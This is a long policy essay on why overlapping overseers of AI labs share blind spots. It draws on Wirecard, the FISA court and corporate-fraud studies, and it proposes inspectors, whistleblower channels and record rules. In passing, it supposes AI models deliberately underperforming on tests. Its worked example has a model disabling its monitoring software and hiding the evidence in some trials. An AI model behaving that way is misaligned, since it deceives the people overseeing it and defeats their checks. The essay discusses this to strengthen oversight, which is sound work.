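About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Programs from different universities shared faults, so having the same teachers can't fully explain them. Experience didn't help much either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that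 ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one fairly small program and may not apply to others. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and the two accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

No one can easily tell whether an AI model is deliberately underperforming on a test, so five evaluators could each run their own tests and all reach the same wrong answer.

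### When extra guards make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. A single fault might defeat all the guards at once, for example if an extra guard secretly worked for the attackers. Guards may also shirk if they expect a colleague to respond, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

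Adding outside checks could create new risks at AI labs. If six outside organisations hold a lab's secrets and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious breach every year, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 11 per cent. A lab whose model has passed five reviews may also feel able to release it with weaker safeguards.

How much this matters depends on how much people shirk when they have colleagues. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's example of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn finds it more plausible that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job.

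| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards are best and six are useless under Sagan's figures, while under Bunn's milder figures the first extra guards help a lot and later ones make little difference. Bunn points out that nobody has published data showing which pattern is right, and that mock attacks could provide some.

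Guards can also be braver when there are more of them. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from terrorists because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expects that reinforcements would make them more likely to fight. Similarly, a small AI evaluator might find it easier to criticise a lab if two others were saying the same thing. But Bunn also warns that hurried recruitment lowers standards, and this could easily happen with AI auditors if Congress suddenly required audits of every lab.

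### When the auditor knows

An auditor may find a problem and agree not to report it. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a company whose shareholders use an auditor because the manager knows more than they do. The audit can miss problems, so an auditor who reports nothing may have found nothing. This lets the manager pay the auditor to keep quiet.

Heavier penalties can make such deals harder to prevent. Suppose a lab would lose $10 million if its auditor reported a hidden test result. The lab would pay up to $10 million for silence, so whoever relies on the audit must make honest reporting worth more than that to the auditor. If the penalty rises to $1 billion, the lab can offer up to $1 billion. Kofman and Lawarrée find that the harshest possible deterrent is therefore not the best one. This weakens the case for raising fines until concealment is unprofitable.

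A renewed contract, another year of access or the prospect of a job could sway an auditor without a bribe, and neither side would need to mention it. The pollution auditors in Gujarat misreported when only their ordinary fees were at stake. If a regulator, an insurer and a board all rely on such an auditor's opinion, they will all miss whatever the auditor chose to overlook.

Kofman and Lawarrée model internal auditors as free but open to collusion, and external auditors as expensive but honest. The best contract in their model may involve sending in external auditors at random. Real external auditors can collude too, so the assumption that they are honest is optimistic.

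### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, had many overseers. On 22 June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Union's markets authority (ESMA), reconstructs what German supervisors had known.

The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard. A private panel called FREP could examine Wirecard's published accounts, and the state regulator, BaFin, could take over if it had substantial doubts about the panel's work. Munich prosecutors handled suspected crimes. Journalists had the best information, although they had no official role.

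The Financial Times began to question Wirecard's accounts in 2015. The following year a whistleblower told FREP that some of the figures did not add up. FREP, which was already examining the company's 2014 accounts, found nothing wrong with them. In February 2017 BaFin asked whether a new magazine article changed that conclusion, and FREP replied that it did not. ESMA thinks FREP should have been more sceptical, and faults it for not examining any of the next three years' accounts.

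BaFin took more interest in Wirecard's critics than in Wirecard. After investors published a hostile report on the company in 2016, BaFin advised prosecutors to investigate more than 30 of them, according to GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*.

On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. Two days later BaFin opened an investigation into whether somebody was manipulating Wirecard's share price. On Friday 15 February prosecutors emailed BaFin a sworn statement that Wirecard's lawyers had used to support a legal complaint, according to documents seen by Reuters. On Monday BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard's shares, or betting that their price would fall, for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two journalists. Prosecutors dropped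 their inquiry into the journalists the following year, after finding no evidence that they had colluded with investors.

The statement came to BaFin from a prosecutor, so it may have seemed like independent confirmation of Wirecard's story, even though the company's own lawyers had been using it. The ban then made Wirecard's claim to be a victim of manipulation more believable to others, as Insurance Journal (2021) notes. Germany's central bank had said that financial stability did not require a ban, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). ESMA had approved the ban, so it was reviewing a scandal in which it had played a small part.

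BaFin also asked FREP on 15 February to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018, but FREP hadn't finished when the company collapsed 16 months later. On 24 April 2019 the Financial Times reported that three obscure partner companies had supplied 95 per cent of Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The next day Wirecard published its 2018 accounts with a clean opinion from EY. In October Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate the allegations, and FREP decided to wait for the results. As late as May 2020, BaFin twice concluded that it had no substantial doubts about FREP's examination.

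ESMA found that BaFin and FREP disagreed about who was responsible for what in a case of suspected fraud, and that secrecy rules limited what they could tell each other. BaFin's accounting team missed some important press stories. BaFin also reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail that the ministry could have influenced the case, though ESMA saw no concrete evidence that it did.

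The overseers could have checked Wirecard's story without its help. An internal document listed 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through a partner in Dubai. The Financial Times found that eight had already ceased trading, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. BaFin could have called these clients too. Wirecard's claim to hold the cash collapsed in June 2020, when the banks that supposedly held it disowned the documents confirming it. The Financial Times later reported that EY had gone about three years without asking one of those banks directly.

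Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies any involvement in the fraud. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reports that a Munich court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

An AI regulator could easily repeat BaFin's mistake. A lab might tell the regulator that a critic was leaking secrets or secretly working for a competitor, and this might sometimes be true. But it would still need to find out whether the criticism was correct.

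### The surveillance court and the committees

BaFin received conflicting signals and believed the wrong ones, whereas the overseers of American surveillance got almost all their information from the agencies they were overseeing.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. In 2006 it began approving a programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected the phone records of millions of Americans. The court allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In 2009 the judges learned that only about 2,000 of the 17,000 numbers in use had passed that test, according to Shackford's *Rubber stumped*.

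By then the judges had been renewing the programme for almost three years based on a false description. Possibly no one lied. The NSA explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked. A large AI lab could mislead its overseers in the same way if the people answering their questions didn't know what another team's agents were doing.

Judge Reggie Walton shut down parts of the phone programme once he knew of violations, according to emptywheel's *Questioning Bill Barr's "No Collusion" Propaganda*. But the court couldn't look for violations itself. After the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013, Walton told The Washington Post that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it received (quoted in WSWS, 2013).

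Defenders of the NSA's programme counted each renewal as a separate endorsement. Senator Barbara Mikulski said at a hearing that 36 legal opinions had found it constitutional. emptywheel's *When Judge Reggie Walton Disappeared the FBI Director* (2014) points out that the court wrote no opinion on whether the programme was legal until 29 August 2013, after its judges had approved it 33 times. Those approvals provided much less assurance than 33 independent checks would have, because the judges all relied on the NSA's account.

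Congress's intelligence committees didn't have much independent information either. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, received an internal NSA audit of rule violations only after The Washington Post asked her staff about it. She admitted that the committee should do more to verify the agency's reports itself. Officials also told Congress that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. A federal privacy board then examined the classified evidence and could not find one investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference.

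A later case shows several checks failing in a row. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained permission four times to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Justice Department lawyers reviewed each application, and a different judge approved each one. But FBI staff had given the lawyers false information and withheld facts that hurt the FBI's case, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* lists seven significant errors or omissions in the first application, including the FBI's failure to mention that another government agency had approved Page as a contact. The Justice Department's inspector general discovered the errors by reading the FBI's own files.

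The judges did scrutinize requests. The court reported in Walton's *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that its questions had led to substantive changes in about a quarter of the matters it handled over three months. Careful judges could improve an application that was vague or asked for too much, but they had no way to notice a fact that the FBI had left out.

EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* explains that since 2024 the government has had to certify that its applications to the court are accurate and to disclose information that might undermine them. This should reduce careless errors, but the court still depends on the government to recognise what it ought to disclose.

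### What AI labs' overseers have in common

AI labs' overseers look quite diverse, but they share several dependencies.

- Records: auditors, inspectors, committees and plaintiffs' lawyers all end up reading the lab's own logs, so a gap in the logs affects every one of them.
- Evaluators: a few organisations do most of the expert work. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, testified about it to the Senate and now has staff inside Anthropic. If METR made a mistake, an inspection report, a Senate hearing and several news stories might all repeat it.
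- Methods: evaluators may leave out the same things. Eric Syphard of the contractor Booz Allen told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities, or how much their answers vary with the prompt.
- Funders and former colleagues: Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded both Apollo and Redwood Research. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. People also move between labs and evaluators, and Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left for METR.
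- AI tools: the Hugging Face investigators used an OpenAI model to read OpenAI's records. AI makes extra reviews cheap, but five reviews by the same model may have the same blind spots.
- The executive branch: the Commerce Department, which tests models, and the Justice Department, which Congress needs for contempt prosecutions, both answer to the president. A president who wanted to protect a lab could weaken both checks at once, and the White House already has some influence over the federal testing centre.
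- Assumptions about each other: a lab's board may rely on the outside auditor, who relies on the internal audit team, while a regulator takes comfort from both.

The dependence on records is probably the most serious, because it affects nearly everyone and a lab can exploit it without persuading anybody to cooperate. It can also cause trouble by accident, as it may have when OpenAI replaced the agents' server.

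Personal ties are harder to judge. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials correctly say that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. The more likely danger is that people who have worked together for years will find the same arguments convincing. This could make them too trusting of a lab they know well, or too worried about a risk their circle often discusses. Some White House officials and AI executives already consider the evaluators too close to the top labs.

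Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rivals would have the expertise and little wish to flatter one another. But Curi reports that some people doubt the labs would agree to it, because they compete so fiercely. The labs might also share an interest in playing down dangers that could lead to regulation of them all.

The overseers' assumptions about each other are easy to overlook because each decision seems sensible. A busy regulator has good reason to spend less time on a lab that has just passed an audit. If the auditor and the regulator each miss 30 per cent of problems independently, only 9 per cent get past both. That rises to 30 per cent if the regulator accepts the auditor's opinion, and the public still believes that two bodies have checked.

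### What overlapping checks still catch

The arithmetic at the start of this section applies only if the lab hides the vital fact completely, which is difficult. Suppose the lab leaves some trace, and each of the five overseers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it. If those chances are independent, at least one overseer notices 83 per cent of the time, and the share of problems that all five miss falls from 20 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. Extra overseers therefore help against careless or partial concealment, even if they all rely on the lab.

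Knight and Leveson's experiment also supports this. University of Washington course notes conclude from it that extra versions of a program may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one. The experiment's figures are more encouraging than that. A program picked at random failed on about 700 of the million cases, while two picked at random both failed on only about 13. If failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on fewer than one, so the second program was much less useful than it would have been in that case, but it was still very useful.

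A false account is also harder to maintain when several overseers ask about the same event in different ways. The lab has to keep its answers to an auditor, a court and a committee consistent, and more of its staff have to go along with the false account. Even two sets of records from the same lab can expose a gap, as the Hugging Face investigators found when they checked OpenAI's transcripts against the message board.

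Knight and Leveson, however, tested their programs on random cases, and a lab with something to hide doesn't choose at random which records to remove. Its staff know which records the overseers rely on, and may know what each overseer has asked for in the past. They can target the one log that would reveal the problem, and it is safest for them to delete it before anyone asks for it.

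## Which combinations of checks can work

Overseers can rely on one another only if, between them, they can detect a problem, verify that it is real, get the information to a person with power over the lab, get that person to decide to act, and make the decision binding on the lab. Deleting a log stops every overseer who needed it, and even when the log survives, the problem it records may go unfixed if any of these steps is missing.

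### What each layer can do

The table rates the five layers as they worked in the United States at the end of 2026.

| Layer | Detect the problem | Verify it | Pass it to someone with power | Decide what to do | Bind the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Weakly: they wait for reports and complaints | Weakly: they have subpoenas but few technical staff | Well: they can hold hearings and alert agencies | Weakly: a new law can take years | Well, once a law passes |
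| Courts | Not at all: somebody has to sue | Well: they have discovery and sworn answers | Well: the judge already has power | Weakly: usually only after harm | Well |
| Expert inspectors | Well, within the scope the lab accepts | Well, if the lab supplies the records | Weakly: contracts and redactions get in the way | Not at all | Not at all |
| Auditors | Weakly: they look for breaches of a standard | Well, for specific claims | Weakly: often only the lab sees the full report | Not at all | Not at all |
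| Press and insiders | Well, if somebody talks | Weakly: the lab holds the proof | Well: they can publish or go to officials | Not at all | Not at all |

The overseers most likely to find a hidden problem have no power to make a lab fix it. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. Courts can order a lab to fix a problem, but only after someone has found it.

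### How the chances multiply

Suppose overseers detect 30 per cent of hidden problems, and each of the four later steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 20 per cent.

| Arrangement | Share of hidden problems that get fixed |
|---|---|
| One route to detection at 30%, later steps at 90% each | 20% |
| The same route, with all four later steps perfect | 30% |
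| Two independent routes at 30% each, later steps at 90% | 33% |
| Two independent routes, with all four later steps perfect | 51% |

If two independent routes each detect 30 per cent of problems, together they detect 51 per cent, because both miss only 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). Adding a second mediocre way of finding problems therefore does more good than perfecting every step after detection. The second route has to be independent, though, because an auditor who reads the same incomplete logs as the inspector adds much less.

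The answer changes if one of the later steps is very weak. If a decision binds the lab only 10 per cent of the time and the other figures stay the same, overseers fix about 2 per cent of problems. Adding a second route to detection raises this to less than 4 per cent, but raising the chance of a binding decision to 90 per cent instead brings it back to 20 per cent.

American oversight of models that labs use internally is probably closer to this second case. Before Congress pays for many more people to look for dangerous models, it should therefore make sure that somebody has the power to stop one. Better detection is worth more once that power exists, but it may also get harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because their behaviour is harder to understand.

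### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Nobody has counted who finds hidden problems at AI labs, but economists have done so for corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played an important part in uncovering them, although the usual theories of corporate governance paid these groups little attention.

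An earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), describes the sample of 216 cases. Each company had at least $750 million in assets and had faced a shareholder lawsuit that the researchers judged to have merit. The frauds were only alleged, because the companies settled without a verdict. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

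Management or the board revealed 64 of the frauds. The table shows who revealed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
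| Journalists and academics | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |

Employees came across frauds during their ordinary work, so discovering them took little extra effort. Employees may also have led the press to some of the frauds it exposed, since the researchers couldn't rule out secret tips.

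AI labs lack some of these detectors. Short sellers and analysts found 28 per cent of the frauds, but they mostly study the finances of listed companies. Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026, and a hidden safety test won't appear in a company's accounts.

The study also shows that most people gain little by speaking up. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. Among employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job.

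Paying employees to report fraud seems to help. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such claims are common in health care, where employees revealed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. But after Congress strengthened job protection for whistleblowers in 2002, the share of frauds that employees revealed fell from 18 to 13 per cent. The auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent after new rules gave them more responsibility for finding fraud and made them less dependent on management, though the researchers couldn't tell which change mattered most.

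A legislature could offer AI lab employees a similar reward, but it would also need larger fines. Thirty per cent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which wouldn't tempt an engineer who stood to lose $3 million in shares.

None of this counts undetected frauds. To estimate those, the same three economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After its client Enron failed in 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and investors, regulators and journalists examined them unusually closely. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that this scrutiny revealed three times as much fraud at these companies as at companies with other auditors.

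Andersen's clients don't seem to have been more dishonest than other companies before the collapse. If they weren't, ordinary scrutiny catches at most about a third of frauds, and probably fewer, because the extra scrutiny must have missed some too. The economists infer that at least 10 per cent of large companies were involved in fraud.

The figure for AI labs could be higher or lower than a third. Their staff talk to outsiders about safety more than most companies' accountants talk about the books. But labs don't have to publish audited results of their safety tests in a standard form, as listed companies must with their accounts.

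### One hidden test result, three combinations

One example shows where different combinations of checks fall short. Suppose a lab tests a model that its researchers are about to start using. In 6 of 200 trials, the model switches off the software that monitors it and hides the evidence. Under the lab's safety framework, such a result must delay internal use. A manager decides that the test was flawed and asks for an easier one, which the model passes. The lab records only the second test in its risk report, although twenty employees know about both.

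#### Voluntary evaluators and the press

An embedded evaluator with access like METR's at Anthropic might come across the original result in a message or a log, but one with a narrower assignment probably wouldn't. If one of the twenty employees mentioned the result to Apollo at OpenAI, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before publishing it.

One of the twenty might tell a reporter instead. The lab could then reply that the test was flawed. This might be partly true, but readers couldn't check without the transcripts.

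Even if the evaluator and the reporter both got the story right, the lab would still decide whether to keep using the model. The White House accord wouldn't change this, because it is voluntary and, as AP notes, President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Publicity made OpenAI change its exit agreements in days, but the company lost little by doing that and would lose much more by giving up its best research model. This combination of checks can find the problem, but nobody involved can order the lab to fix it.

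#### Audits, reporting duties and whistleblower protection

A lab could instead face annual audits like those in Illinois, along with reporting duties and whistleblower protection like California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind California's law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Some contributors to that report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports. They think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

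The auditor might arrive ten months after the test. An auditor who saw both results would report a breach, because the lab's framework forbids what the manager did, but the lab could show the auditor only the easier test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, arguing that an audit of whether a lab follows its own framework doesn't check whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Khan suggests that labs also file an unredacted copy with a regulator, which would expose an unjustified redaction but not a result that the lab had left out of both versions.

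The duty to report incidents might not apply, because the model misbehaved during a test. California's law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it would exclude an internal model even outside testing. Lawmakers may find it hard to write a better definition of a reportable incident. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents it covers.

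If the lab's risk report is misleading, the best hope is for one of the twenty employees to take the original result to California's attorney general, with legal protection. The attorney general can demand the records and compare them with what the lab published, and so can verify the report far better than a reporter could.

This combination of checks goes further than voluntary evaluation because officials can prove what happened. But the attorney general can then seek only a small fine, of up to $1 million per violation. The researchers can keep using the model in the meantime, and nobody has clear authority to suspend it.

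#### Statutory inspectors, court-backed access and legislative review

Government inspectors with a legal right to enter the lab can test the model themselves, which is a great advantage because the lab can hide a file more easily than it can hide the model's behaviour. If the model misbehaves in 3 per cent of trials, inspectors who run a similar test 200 times will almost certainly see it misbehave at least once, provided the model doesn't recognise the test.

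The SAFE AI Act would place such inspectors inside labs and have them test models before internal use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would also create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. If a lab refused to hand over the original transcripts, the inspectors could ask a judge to order it to. A court order would also help with the constitutional limits on searches.

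Inspection would be much weaker if inspectors couldn't stop a model. OpenAI's blueprint would require federal evaluation before release, but Khan points out that the evaluator couldn't block a model, and that the lab could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline.

Even with the power to block, this combination fails if the official who holds that power doesn't want to use it. The commerce secretary answers to a president who might want the model for national security, or might not want to upset the stock market. A congressional committee could question the inspectors under oath and publish their findings. It couldn't order the secretary to act, but it could make inaction embarrassing. The combination also depends on the inspectors knowing that the model exists.

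Statutory inspection is the strongest of these combinations because it can do all five jobs. Adding whistleblower protection would make it stronger still, because whistleblowers give inspectors a second source of evidence and could alert them to a model that the lab had not declared. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight of AI research, so inspectors would also have a rule to enforce against the manager in this example.

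The switch from state to federal oversight could leave a gap. Khan warns that Congress might override state laws before the federal system is ready to replace them. The SAFE AI Act would keep stronger state laws in force, which matters because most of its own rules would not take effect for 18 months.

### Evidence outside the lab

All three combinations still depend on the lab for much of their evidence. Other people hold some of it.

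#### Cloud providers, customers and victims

Labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, whose billing and usage records show how many chips a lab used and for how long. A regulator could compare those records with the training runs the lab has declared. If the lab had paid for 100,000 chips for three months and declared no new model, the regulator would have reason to ask what the chips were used for.

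These records would not help find the hidden test, because 200 trials use a tiny share of a lab's computing. Cloud companies also aren't very independent of the labs. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres.

Customers see what a released model does on their systems and can keep their own logs. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers in light of new reporting duties and to restrict what AI systems may do. A contract could require a lab to tell customers about any incident that affected the same model elsewhere. A large bank would be more likely than a small firm to get such a clause.

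Victims' records can be excellent, as Hugging Face's were, but they exist only after an attack. Clients and competitors together revealed fewer than 5 per cent of the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues. Regulators should ask for all these records, but they should not expect to learn much from them about a model that has never been used outside the lab.

#### Records made by the chips

Chips could also record what a lab does with them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system in which each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training. The lab keeps a record of the training run, and inspectors later check whether the fingerprints from a sample of chips match that record.

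Inspectors wouldn't need to check many chips. Suppose a lab secretly used 500 of its 50,000 chips to train an undeclared model. A random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those 500.

The technology isn't ready for this. Some chips can already prove which software they are running, but a regulator would need to trust that proof even when the lab had the chip on its premises. In October 2025, academics showed that somebody with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys that such proofs depend on. Engineers would also have to show that the fingerprints work for training runs across many thousands of chips. Even then, a lab could avoid the fingerprints by using older chips.

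Even a perfect system would only show how much computing a lab had done and on which model. It could reveal that a model existed, and an inspector could then ask to test that model, but the system wouldn't reveal the result of a safety test.

#### Private interviews with staff

Interviews could start much sooner. An employee who would never contact an official might still answer a direct question truthfully, especially if refusing or lying carried a legal risk.

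Suppose the 20 employees who know about the hidden test work in a department of 60. An inspector who interviews ten people from the department at random has a 99 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If each employee who knows has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning the test when interviewed, the inspector hears about it roughly two times in three. When fear cut each employee's chance of volunteering the information to 1 per cent, the chance that anyone would speak was only 18 per cent.

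The inspector should choose whom to interview, and management shouldn't be in the room or receive a transcript. Choosing people at random also protects employees, because being interviewed then doesn't show that somebody has complained. The inspector should interview enough people that the lab can't easily guess who talked, although it probably could if only two people knew about the test.

Employees' statements still need checking. In the example, an honest engineer might not know why the manager rejected the original test, but the inspector would know which transcripts to ask for.

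#### A direct line to a regulator

An evaluator who finds a hidden result should be able to tell a regulator without first negotiating with the lab. The policy writer Anton Leicht proposes embedding private evaluators in labs permanently and letting them contact government agencies directly. Leicht thinks private evaluators have more expertise than the government and a better relationship with lab staff. They would also remain useful whichever department ends up running AI policy.

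Anthropic's draft bill includes a narrower version, the 72-hour deadline for reporting imminent risks. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the 72 hours would run from the end of the assessment. An evaluator who found the hidden test in the first week of a three-month assessment could therefore wait until the assessment ended to report it. The 72 hours should start when the evaluator has good reason to think the danger is real.

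A law would also need to override any confidentiality clause that stopped the evaluator from talking to the regulator. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it.

Leicht acknowledges that evaluators may grow too close to their hosts, and that the government would still have to decide what to do with each warning. Letting evaluators report directly to the government could also make lab staff more guarded, since employees might speak freely to METR partly because it can't fine their employer. That would be a real loss, but evaluators who learn of a dangerous model aren't much use if they can't tell anyone with the power to act.

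#### Missing records as evidence against the lab

If a lab can't produce the record of a required test, a regulator could assume that the model failed it until the lab repeats the test with inspectors watching. This rule would remove much of the advantage of deleting a log. Tax authorities similarly disallow a deduction when the taxpayer has no receipt.

Assuming that missing test results are bad is fairer when labs rarely lose records by accident. Suppose that 10 per cent of results are bad, and that labs destroy half of those. If they also lose 2 per cent of good results by accident, about 74 per cent of missing results are bad. If they lose 20 per cent of good results, about 22 per cent are.

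The law should therefore say exactly which records labs must keep, and for how long, before it penalises them for losing any. Requiring labs to register every test with the regulator before running it would be especially useful. In the example, the regulator would know that the original test had taken place, so the manager couldn't quietly replace it with another. The rule can't help with tests that a lab never registered, so the regulator would still need employees who are willing to report them.

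Repeating a test also requires the lab to keep the exact model that was tested. Storing a copy is cheap by a frontier lab's standards, but it adds another copy that could be stolen.

### What stronger oversight costs

The risk of theft is a serious objection to some of these ideas. A 2025 Senate bill would make labs give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A thief who took the weights would have the model itself and could remove its safeguards, while a stolen inspector's report might reveal only a weakness. Inspectors can avoid much of this risk by leaving the weights at the lab and running their tests on its computers, but they would have to accept some risk that the lab interfered with the tests.

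Waiting for approval also delays the benefits of a model that could find security flaws or help develop a drug. Dario Amodei has nevertheless proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before labs use powerful new models to develop more advanced ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company can evidently survive a delay of that length, but the delay is easier to accept when competitors have to wait too, which is an argument for requiring it by law.

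Delays caused by a shortage of inspectors are harder to justify. If five labs each release a major model every 110 days, they produce about 17 a year. A team that needs six weeks per model can evaluate eight or nine a year. With one team, the government would have to delay about half the models or, under a deadline like the one in OpenAI's blueprint, let them through unexamined. Two teams could just about keep up if there were no staff illness and no lab released two models at once. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier labs, having the government assess models could be faster and more independent than building a private industry to do it.

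The main problem for smaller firms is the fixed cost. If oversight costs every covered company $20 million a year, that is 4 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes able to compete with the leaders. An industry fee proportional to revenue would ease this.

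Legislators can also exempt small companies, but they have to choose the threshold carefully. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue is above $500 million or their annual AI research budget is above $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product would therefore be exempt from the Act, even if it had built the most dangerous model in the country, but Anthropic's framework would cover it if it budgeted more than $1 billion a year for AI research.

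The hardest risk to limit is that a government misuses its access. Inspectors inside a lab could read customers' conversations, learn which models a political opponent's campaign uses, or look for an excuse to punish a company that had criticised the president. Anthropic's fear of such misuse has a basis in its dispute with the Pentagon and in the export controls that forced it to withdraw its best models. Leicht worries that giving national security agencies too large a role would put AI beyond democratic control, and prefers private evaluators partly because they keep officials out of companies' daily work.

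The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Anthropic's draft would restrict the government much more by requiring a judge's order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

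A law could reduce the danger of abuse without requiring a trial before every emergency action. It could bar inspectors from customer data unless they had a specific reason to see it, and forbid them to pass what they found to the police or intelligence agencies without a warrant. It could also separate the people who inspect a model from the official who decides whether to stop it. The inspectors could send their findings to that official and, at the same time, to the senior Republican and Democrat on a congressional committee. This would make it harder for an administration to suppress warnings about labs it favored or invent them to punish others.
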